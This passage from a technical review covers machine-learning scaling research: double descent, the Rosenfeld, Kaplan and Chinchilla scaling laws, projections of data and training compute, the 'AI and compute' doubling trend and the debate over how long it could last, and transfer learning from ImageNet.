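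Double descent matters less in practice than these experiments might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the peak appears when researchers train without regularization (restraints such as weight decay) or early stopping (ending training once the error on held-out examples stops falling). In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models scale, and suggest these precautions as a reason. Double descent also occurs outside deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model and traces it to about three decades before Belkin's work.

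The textbook expectation is *refuted* as a general rule, because networks that fit every training example often do well on new ones. It still describes many models that are too small to fit their training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had, and they considered the U-shaped curve the better guide for these smaller networks.

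### One formula for data and model size

Making a network larger may neither harm nor improve its performance. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for a formula to predict how much a given increase in data or parameters would help. They used six image datasets, from ImageNet down to 5,640 pictures of textures, and three text datasets, the largest with 100 million words. For each dataset, they trained 42 to 49 combinations of data size and model size, repeatedly halving the data and dividing the number of parameters by four, mostly by making the layers narrower. They kept the training settings fixed throughout, whereas the Baidu group had tuned them at every size.

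Increasing only the number of examples, n, or only the number of parameters, m, eventually stopped helping. The formula follows from this observation. In the earlier learning-curve formula, m was the number of examples.

- With the data fixed, a growing network's error falls as a power law towards a floor that depends on the data: b·m^(−β) + floor(n).
- With the network fixed, a growing dataset gives a·n^(−α) + floor(m).
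- In an enormous network, the term b·m^(−β) vanishes and only floor(n) remains. But an enormous network also has a learning curve, which falls as a·n^(−α) towards some constant c. So floor(n) must equal a·n^(−α) + c.

Putting this floor into the first expression gives

error = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where c is the error that remains with unlimited data and an unlimited network. Rosenfeld and colleagues treated a, b, α and β as constants, which is a simplification.

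As an invented example of how the error saturates, suppose the photograph sorter's data term is 10% at 100,000 photographs and its size term is 10% at 1 million parameters. Each term halves when its own quantity grows tenfold, and c is 2%.

| Parameters | 100,000 photographs | 1 million photographs | 10 million photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22.0% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| 10 million | 17.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
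| 100 million | 14.5% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| 1 billion | 13.3% | 8.3% | 5.8% |

With 100,000 photographs, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the error by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5 and the third by about 1.2. No network trained on that many photographs can get below 12% error, however large it is. Increasing both photographs and parameters tenfold lowers the error from 22% to 12%, and a second tenfold increase in both lowers it to 7%.

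Like the learning-curve formula, the sum gives errors worse than guessing for very small datasets, and it does the same for very small networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore added a correction. If s stands for the whole sum and g for the error of guessing, their corrected formula reduces to

error = g·s / √(s² + η²)

where η is another fitted constant. When s is much larger than η, the error is close to g. When s is much smaller, the error is roughly (g/η)·s, which is the original sum on a different scale. They chose this form for convenience and had no theory behind it.

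The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to small runs and predicting the error of larger ones. For ImageNet, the small runs used at most a sixteenth of the parameters (1.6 million) and an eighth of the data (about 150,000 photographs). The predictions were too high by 4.5% of the true error on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. If the true error was 30%, the average prediction would be a little over 31%. For the largest text dataset, the mean deviation was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. Both means are averages of signed deviations, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the standard deviation matters as much as the mean.

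The predictions were poor where the small runs did barely better than guessing, as on the aircraft and texture datasets. On one image dataset, the error also rose slightly again in the largest networks because of ordinary overfitting, which a formula with steadily falling terms cannot describe. The fitted c implies a minimum error of nearly 20% on ImageNet, but this estimate comes from one family of networks with one set of training settings and may not be a limit set by the photographs themselves.

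The formula's numerical projections are *confirmed* over the range that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested. Villalobos reviewed dozens of later papers and concluded that the formula's two power-law terms approximate the error well for many tasks and architectures, except where a model is just starting to do better than guessing or is approaching its lowest possible error.

### Splitting a computing budget

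Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each example, or for each token of text. A single pass through the data therefore takes roughly 6·n·m operations, so with the same compute, a larger network must train on less data. In the invented table, 1 million parameters with 10 million photographs take as much compute as 100 million parameters with 100,000 photographs, and both give an error of 14.5%. Ten million parameters with 1 million photographs take the same compute and give an error of 12%.

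At the best split, a 1% larger network gains exactly as much as the 1% loss of data costs. For the joint formula, this happens when

α·a·n^(−α) = β·b·m^(−β)

If C is the compute, the best number of parameters grows as C^(α/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the balancing condition in 2019, but their data were not enough to determine how to divide compute between parameters and data for language models. Their fitted exponents imply that parameters should grow as C^0.57 on the largest text dataset, and as C^0.70 and C^0.82 on the two smaller ones.

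In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to reduce. When no other factor limited the model, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

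Their joint formula resembles Rosenfeld's but has no constant c and combines the terms differently:

loss = [(M/m)^(α_m/α_n) + N/n]^(α_n)

M and N are fitted constants that set the scale, and the joint fit gave α_m = 0.076 and α_n = 0.103. The formula reduces to a power law in parameters alone when data is unlimited, and to a power law in data alone when network size is unlimited. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid overfitting.

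For this formula, the balancing rule would make parameters grow as about C^0.57, but Kaplan and colleagues recommended C^0.73 for parameters and C^0.27 for data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since data has the larger one. Kaplan and colleagues had based it on a different formula, which gives the loss from the number of parameters and the number of training steps. In that formula, the part of the loss due to short training shrinks quickly, with an exponent of 0.76, so long training is rarely worth the compute. They advised developers to stop when the loss was still about 10% above its final value. They calculated that, compared with training to within 2% of that value, this would reach the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute.

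"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported a conflict between its own results. If training data grew only as C^0.27, where C is compute, there would eventually be too little of it to prevent overfitting, and the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The paper estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day), so its scaling laws had to fail at or before that point. It conjectured that this was also the point at which transformers would have extracted all the reliable information in text. The conjecture is *undecided*. The estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they assume a split between parameters and data that developers soon abandoned.

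### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each of several sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.50.
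2. They fixed nine budgets, tried many sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted a sum of two power laws and a constant, the same form as Rosenfeld's, to all the results and calculated the best split from it. The exponent was 0.46.

All three of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods imply that parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate. For ten times the compute, they would make both about 3.2 times as large, while Kaplan and colleagues would make the model more than five times as large and use less than twice as much data.

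The difference is clearest for a single compute budget. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, took 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train, or about 6,670 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan's rule uses a theoretical minimum compute, which is half of what developers use at the recommended setting, so the formula's input is 3,330 petaflop/s-days. The optimal number of parameters is then 1.3 billion × 3,330^0.73, or about 485 billion. Dividing the full 5.76 × 10^23 operations by six times this number gives about 200 billion tokens. The table compares this split with the one from Hoffmann's first method and with those of the two models that were built.

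| Split of roughly the same budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Hoffmann's rule, first method | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute would train a model of about 14 trillion parameters on about 700 billion tokens, and would mainly need more hardware to hold the model. Under Hoffmann's rule, the developer would train a model of about 670 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, and would mainly need more text.

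Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their rule. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection of text, and it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Some of the improvement may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and its slightly different mix of text. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which may have included more of the passages used to measure loss, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the losses than on tests such as MMLU. Still, Chinchilla did better on nearly every test at a quarter of Gopher's size, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's rule.

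That rule is *refuted*, as is the suggestion by Kaplan et al. that big models may matter more than big data. Their broader expectation that larger language models would keep improving is *confirmed*, but only if the data grows too. Chinchilla-style training also makes the memorisation that textbooks warned about even less likely, because it uses 20 tokens per parameter and less than one full pass through the text.

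### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blame the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, planned for about 130 billion tokens. For the loss after shorter training, they used intermediate points of these long runs. The learning rate is still high at such a point, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there.

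The penalty is greatest for the shortest training runs. On small budgets, it would have made short runs look less worthwhile than they were, so the best model seemed smaller than it was. The penalty faded on larger budgets, so the best size seemed to grow faster with budget than it did. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found that they made little difference to fully trained models, but they recommended stopping well before full training.

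The sizes of the models also mattered. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a straight line on logarithmic axes would suggest, so even their rule may recommend models that are too large.

A difference in how parameters were counted probably contributed too. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner trends. One of their small transformers had about 0.4 million parameters by this count and another 6.4 million in its embeddings, while embeddings would add only 5% to their standard model with about 1.5 billion parameters. As models grow, the counted parameters therefore increase by a much larger factor than the total, which raises the exponent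 in experiments with small models.

Hoffmann's near-equal split has held up better. The replication mentioned earlier found an exponent of 0.37 for data, compared with the original 0.28. If the exponent for parameters stayed the same, this would move the third method's result from 0.46 to slightly above 0.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) lists other groups that also found data and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate. One of them found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text, so the ratio of 20 does not apply to all datasets.

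Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the loss for a given amount of training compute, but using a model also costs money, roughly in proportion to its parameters. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers later began training small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to use. The extra training compute can be modest. By Kaplan's fits, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

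### From loss to task scores

People want a model to answer questions or write working programs, and a reliable forecast of its cross-entropy loss may be little help in predicting how well it does either. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on the web pages used for training, but they cautioned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

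Chinchilla's results show that a lower loss can predict better average performance without reliably predicting improvement on a particular task. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every kind of text in the collection, yet it did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. On BIG-bench, another set of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% but scored lower on four of 62 tasks. The text it produced was about as toxic as Gopher's.

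People who forecast task scores directly had not done well either. On average, 73 forecasters predicted in 2021 that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla exceeded this in March 2022, more than a year early.

Some of the apparent jumps in ability may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that a model must get all of them right, and that its mistakes are independent. If L is the loss per step, the chance of getting one step right is e^(−L), and the chance of solving the whole problem is e^(−10L). The table halves the loss from row to row:

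| Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% |

A count of solved problems would show almost nothing for the first two models and then a sudden gain, although the loss fell steadily. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention this argument about the abilities of large language models when discussing grokking, in which a small network suddenly does well on new cases long after it has memorised its training set. They note that the jump in accuracy looks striking, while plots of the loss are often less remarkable.

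The argument partly explains the jumps, but they still matter. A user who needs the whole problem solved gets nothing from a model that completes eight steps out of ten. Forecasting the score also requires a good estimate of the loss on that particular task, because small errors in the loss lead to larger errors in the score. If the forecast loss is 0.2 per step and the true loss is 0.15, the model solves 22% of the ten-step problems instead of the predicted 13.5%.

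Evidence also suggests that the choice of measure cannot explain every surprising result. Villalobos cites work from 2022 showing that a little extra pretraining with a different objective greatly improved task performance, and other work from that year showing that breaks in scaling curves are hard to predict from smaller runs. He found that architecture and training settings can matter a lot when the task differs greatly from the training data, so two models with the same loss may not be equally useful. The claim that predictable loss makes task scores predictable remains undecided. It holds reasonably well for averages and for tasks close to the training text, but it has no general support for a single new ability.

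## Projections of the data and computation that progress would need

If a learning curve holds, researchers can use it to calculate how much data they would need to reach a desired error. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos did this for five tasks in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) and concluded that datasets would have to grow 33 to 971 times and models 6.6 to 456 times. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and people soon began to argue about how long that growth could last.

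### From a target error to a dataset

Hestness and colleagues asked deep-learning experts what accuracy would be desirable in products, and consulted earlier estimates of irreducible error. For language, they chose values close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of how predictable English is. They then extended the learning curves that the Baidu group had measured in 2017, assuming that these would stay straight on logarithmic axes. If the error must fall by a factor r and the scaling exponent is b, the data must grow by a factor

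k = r^(1/b)

The Baidu group had also found that the best number of parameters rises as a power law with the amount of data. If the exponent is g, a dataset k times as large needs a model k^g times as large.

For image classification, the best error at the time, counting only the top guess, was 19.4% and the target was 5%, so the error had to fall by a factor of r = 3.88. With b = 0.309, the data would have to grow by a factor k of about 80 (the published figure is 81), from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs to about 103 million. With g = 0.57, the model would have to grow by a factor of 81^0.57, or about 12, to 732 million parameters.

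| Task | Error then | Target | Data multiple | Model multiple | Projected data | Projected parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 | 23 | 77 billion words | 23.8 billion |
| Predicting the next character | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 | 456 | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | 750 | 90 | 97.4 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion |
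| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 | 6.6 | 14 billion characters | 727 million |
| Image classification | 19.4% of top guesses wrong | 5% | 81 | 12 | 103 million images | 732 million |

Nats and bits are units of cross-entropy that use natural and base-2 logarithms, respectively. In the speech row, the printed error rates and exponent of 0.291 give a data multiple of about 20 instead of the 33 listed.

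Hestness and colleagues also estimated how long training would take on one chip similar to Nvidia's V100. A single pass through the data would take about three months for images or speech, 85 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. They also planned in detail a version of the word model that needed less computation, and estimated that 2,048 chips could complete one pass in about a week. All these models except the image classifier were recurrent networks, which need a great deal of memory, so they urged chip designers to provide larger memories and caches, against the trend at the time.

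### What developers trained instead

Text models passed the projected sizes within a few years. The table compares the two projected language models with Gopher and Chinchilla. The compute for the projected models covers one pass through the data. It is calculated from the estimated training times, using Hestness and colleagues' assumption that the chip runs at 80% of its peak speed.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Operations |
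|---|---|---|---|
| Projected word model | 23.8 billion | 77 billion words | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| Projected character model | 146 billion | 3.4 trillion characters | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about nine times as many as the projected word model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, five times as many as the projected character model, which would have taken a single chip 9,600 years to train.

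It is harder to tell whether these models reached the target errors, because the Baidu word models predicted whole words in isolated, shuffled sentences, while later models predict tokens in long passages. A loss of 1.9 nats per token, on text with 1.3 tokens per word, converts to about 2.5 nats per word, almost exactly the target. But the later model would still have had the advantage of a longer context, and the text would have been of a different kind. The published losses of large language models can be compared with the target only if someone tests the models on the same sentences under the same conditions.

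A large enough collection of images already existed. In 2017 the Google team used 300 million images, nearly three times the projected number, but many had wrong labels, so the collection was not equivalent to a larger ImageNet.

The image target is also odd, because Hestness and colleagues appear to have taken the human error rate when any of five guesses may be right and applied it to the much stricter top-guess measure. Their 5% figure came from a review of the ImageNet contest. Some top-guess mistakes are unavoidable when a photograph shows several objects but has only one label. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), Brockman told the US Congress that networks had reached about 98% accuracy on a standard image test where people score about 95%. He was almost certainly using the five-guess measure, because the best top-guess error was still 19.4%.

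The source cited for the speech target is a Microsoft system for conversational speech, while the learning curve comes from Baidu's measurements. Error rates depend heavily on the recordings, so a later system's score on another test would not show whether it had reached 4% on this one. In translation, the share of wrong word pieces also depends on how the software splits words. Neither row's measure generally allows a fair comparison with later systems.

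### Errors in the curve and errors in the assumptions

The curves have no floor for irreducible error, although the language targets are close to the estimated limit of what anyone could predict. Adding a floor could greatly increase the projected data requirement. Suppose that 1.5 nats per word are irreducible and that, at the 2019 dataset size, the curve has the same height and slope as the one Hestness and colleagues used. The reducible error must then fall from 1.87 to 0.98 nats, with an exponent of about 0.12, which takes about 230 times as much data, compared with 100 times without a floor. With a floor of 2.4 nats, it takes about 50,000 times as much. Both floors are hypothetical, but curves that look alike over the measured range can imply very different data requirements near the limit.

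The same problem may affect the image row. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted an error floor of nearly 20% for ImageNet. This is a reason to doubt a straight-line projection down to 5%, though it does not prove that 5% is impossible.

The assumption about architecture turned out to matter more for text, where developers scaled up transformers instead of recurrent networks. Even within the 2019 projections, the choice of model made a large difference. The word and character targets are roughly the same, since 2.48 nats per word is between 0.7 and 0.8 bits per character. But the word model would need the equivalent of 350 to 400 billion characters of text, while the character model would need 3.4 trillion. Part of the gap may come from a slightly stricter character target, but the figures plainly don't measure how much text the task itself requires.

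The projections of how many times larger datasets and models would need to be are *undecided* for all five tasks. They apply to particular networks trained on more data of the same kind, and neither the later text models nor the larger image collection meets those conditions. The assumption that developers would scale up recurrent networks for language is *refuted*. Hestness and colleagues also expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters easily, which is *confirmed*, since GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

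### The 3.4-month doubling

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute behind well-known results in two ways. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, precise enough to measure a trend that spans a factor of 300,000.

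AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, held the record for training compute at the end of the period. Better chips explained part of the growth, but more of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. If compute had doubled every two years, the usual pace of hardware progress, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period.

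OpenAI listed reasons why the trend in compute might continue for several more years. It acknowledged that cost would eventually stop the trend, but concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term. Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, was bolder in his June 2018 testimony, writing that the company expected the trend to continue and that existing technology allowed substantial increases in compute every year for at least five years.

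### Arguments over how long it could last

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when the money would run out. His calculation needs four figures:

- The compute of the largest run grows tenfold in about 0.97 years.
- The price of a given amount of compute falls tenfold in 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run therefore grows tenfold in 1.1 to 1.4 years.
- AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the preparatory runs.
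- A technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's GDP, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak.

An increase from $10 million to $20 billion is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold increases, and would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government could sustain the trend for five or six years. New hardware that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years, so Carey gave an overall limit of 3.5 to 10 years. He stressed that these were upper bounds.

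Carey also calculated what the trend would reach before it stopped. On a middle estimate of the brain's computing power, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. At the 2018 pace of growth, the largest training run would have reached that amount in about three and a half years, around the start of 2022. Carey did not claim that this would produce human-level AI, which would also require a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

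Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018), drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown much faster than people realised, each doubling must have produced less progress than they thought. The advance from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero had taken about 18 doublings, compared with fewer than three at the usual pace of hardware progress. The growth was also harder to sustain than people had assumed. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, barring major changes, and thought people would be underwhelmed by how far the field had come by then.

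### Growth since 2018

The trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computation used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. AlphaGo Zero's training took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-3's took less than twice as many.

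The trend implied that compute would grow about 200,000-fold, or nearly eighteen doublings, by June 2023, the end of Brockman's five years. By then, GPT-4 had used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or seven doublings.

This comparison somewhat understates growth after 2018 because it starts from AlphaGo Zero, an unusual model that used most of its compute to play games for training data. When Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, it found that the compute of the ten largest models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year after 2018, compared with 3.3 when both were included. One possible reason for the slowdown is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

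Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the most recent estimate: the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year, which excludes the roughly elevenfold yearly growth that a 3.4-month doubling implies. Estimates for single models have become less certain since 2018. For instance, Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations.

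The expectation that the 3.4-month doubling would continue is *refuted*. OpenAI warned against confidence in a slowdown but gave no probability or date, so that warning is *undecided*. The broader claim that training compute would keep growing much faster than hardware improves is *confirmed*. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases more than 3,000-fold in five years, while hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves less than sixfold.

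Carey's claim that the pace could not last beyond 3.5 to 10 years has been confirmed, but the limit he calculated did not cause the slowdown, which came years before any company was likely to spend $20 billion on one experiment. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on all its research compute at only about $9 billion. His assumption about prices has held up well. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in just under six years, within his range of 4 to 12 years. No known training run has quite reached his brain-simulation milestone. The largest in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

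Garfinkel expected growth in compute to slow, which is *confirmed*. He also expected progress to slow with it, which is *refuted* unless reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, count as the kind of major change for which he made an exception. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for the best score among models without reasoning. Whether people should be underwhelmed is too much a matter of taste to judge.

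Arguments about whether training computation can keep growing fivefold a year now concern chips and training time as well as money. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and the largest may reach that length around 2027. After that, fivefold growth would have to come entirely from more or faster chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only about 2.5 a year, so the largest run's share of the supply would have to double every year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 100% in less than six years.

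## Transfer in image recognition

Few computer-vision tasks have nearly as many labelled photographs as ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. PASCAL VOC 2007, long a standard test of object detection, has about 5,000 labelled images for training, and a large network trained on those alone does badly on new images. From about 2013, researchers therefore trained networks on ImageNet first and reused them for other tasks. This worked so well that by 2014 they were debating whether the benefit came from ImageNet's labels or simply from the extra images.

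### General and specific layers

The first layer of an image network usually learns to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues note in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that this happens with almost any collection of natural photographs and with very different training objectives. The result is so common that researchers who get anything else suspect a bug. Edges and colours are as useful for finding a bus as for identifying a breed of cat, so networks for both tasks can share this layer.

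The last layer's score for "Siamese cat" is little help in finding a bus. Somewhere between the first layer and the last, the features change from general to specific. The later this change happens, the more of the network a new task can reuse.

Two early studies, DeCAF (2013) and one by Razavian and colleagues (2014), ran new images through nearly all of a network trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on the fixed features. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), such features could outperform hand-designed ones even on tasks very unlike ImageNet classification.

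Object detection was a harder test, because a detector must also locate each object. At a workshop on the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers argued about how far the winning network's success would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC. Girshick, Jitendra Malik and two colleagues tested this in *Rich Feature Hierarchies* (2014) with a system called R-CNN. It takes regions of a picture that might contain an object, resizes each to a fixed square, and runs it through a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on VOC. A separate classifier for each kind of object then scores the resulting features.

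The usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms. On VOC, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, list these scores for VOC 2007:

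| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| DPM, with hand-designed features | 33.7 |
| Regionlets, also with hand-designed features | 41.7 |
| R-CNN trained only on VOC | 40.7 |
| R-CNN pretrained on ImageNet | 54.2 |

Without pretraining, the deep network scored slightly below the better of the two older detectors. Pretraining raised its score by 13.5 points, putting it far ahead of both.

### Copying a network layer by layer

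Yosinski and colleagues measured how well each layer transfers. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves of about 645,000 pictures each and trained an eight-layer network on each half. The random split made the two tasks similar. For example, ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, from tabby to cheetah, and each half received six or seven on average.

They then built new networks for task B in three steps:

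1. They copied the first n layers of a trained network, for every n from 1 to 7.
2. They filled the remaining layers with random numbers.
3. They trained the result on B, either freezing the copied layers or fine-tuning them along with the rest.

Copying from the network trained on A tests transfer. The control copies from the network trained on B instead, which keeps the task the same. The table compares each kind of network with the original network for B, which was right 62.5% of the time.

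| Source of the copied layers | Treatment | Accuracy compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| B | Frozen | Equal for 1 or 2 layers, worst for 4 or 5, nearly equal again for 6 or 7 |
| B | Fine-tuned | About equal |
| A | Frozen | Nearly equal for 1 or 2 layers, slightly lower for 3, clearly lower for 4 to 7 |
| A | Fine-tuned | Higher by 1.6 percentage points on average |

The first row is surprising because those networks lost accuracy when they relearned the same task from the same pictures. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the loss to co-adaptation. During the original training, neighbouring layers adjust to each other, so layer 5 may depend on peculiarities of layer 4. If researchers split the network between the two and freeze the lower part, training a new layer 5 cannot restore the original arrangement. The problem is worst in the middle of the network. Near the top, only one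 or two layers have to be relearned, which is easy.

Networks with frozen layers from A lose performance through broken co-adaptation and also through specialisation, because their upper features suit the categories in A. Comparing them with the control separates the two losses, which a reader who saw only the third row would attribute entirely to specialisation. Broken co-adaptation explains most of the loss when the copy ends at layer 3, 4 or 5, and specialisation explains most of it when the copy ends at layer 6 or 7.

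Fine-tuning removed both losses and produced a gain. Until then, transfer had mainly been used to avoid overfitting on small datasets, but here the new task had 645,000 images of its own. Longer training cannot explain the gain either, because the fine-tuned control trained for as long and scored 1.4 points lower on average. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the effect of the first dataset persists through all the later training.

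"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" tested transfer between less similar tasks by splitting ImageNet into 551 categories of man-made things and 449 of natural things. With seven transferred layers frozen, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 when the categories were split at random. The transferred features were still far better than random ones, since a network with three or more random layers did hardly better than guessing.

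These figures come from a single network design, with few runs for each layer because each run took nine and a half days on a graphics processor. Even the man-made and natural halves are much closer to each other than to medical scans, since both contain ordinary photographs with one label each.

### Better ImageNet networks and other tasks

By 2018, many researchers assumed that a network with higher accuracy on ImageNet would also do better on other vision tasks. Kornblith and colleagues tested this on 12 other classification datasets, using 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. The datasets covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images.

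One percentage point means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%, so they converted every accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.5. They then averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets and correlated the averages with accuracy on ImageNet:

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
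|---|---|
| Fixed features with a simple classifier | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.96 |
| Same design trained from scratch | 0.55 |

The relationship is weaker for any single task, because averaging smooths out differences between datasets. For models trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the five larger datasets but too weak to be statistically significant on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images.

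The 0.99 correlation also depends on Kornblith and colleagues having trained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used versions that other researchers had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and label smoothing, which penalizes predictions that put all the probability on one label. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed the quality of the fixed features about as much as replacing the worst of the networks with the best. Fine-tuning removed most of this difference.

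ImageNet performance was a very good guide to performance on other tasks when comparing similar networks trained in the same way, but a better ImageNet network was not always better elsewhere. Fine-tuning a better network often helped as much as using a method designed specially for transfer.

### Training from scratch

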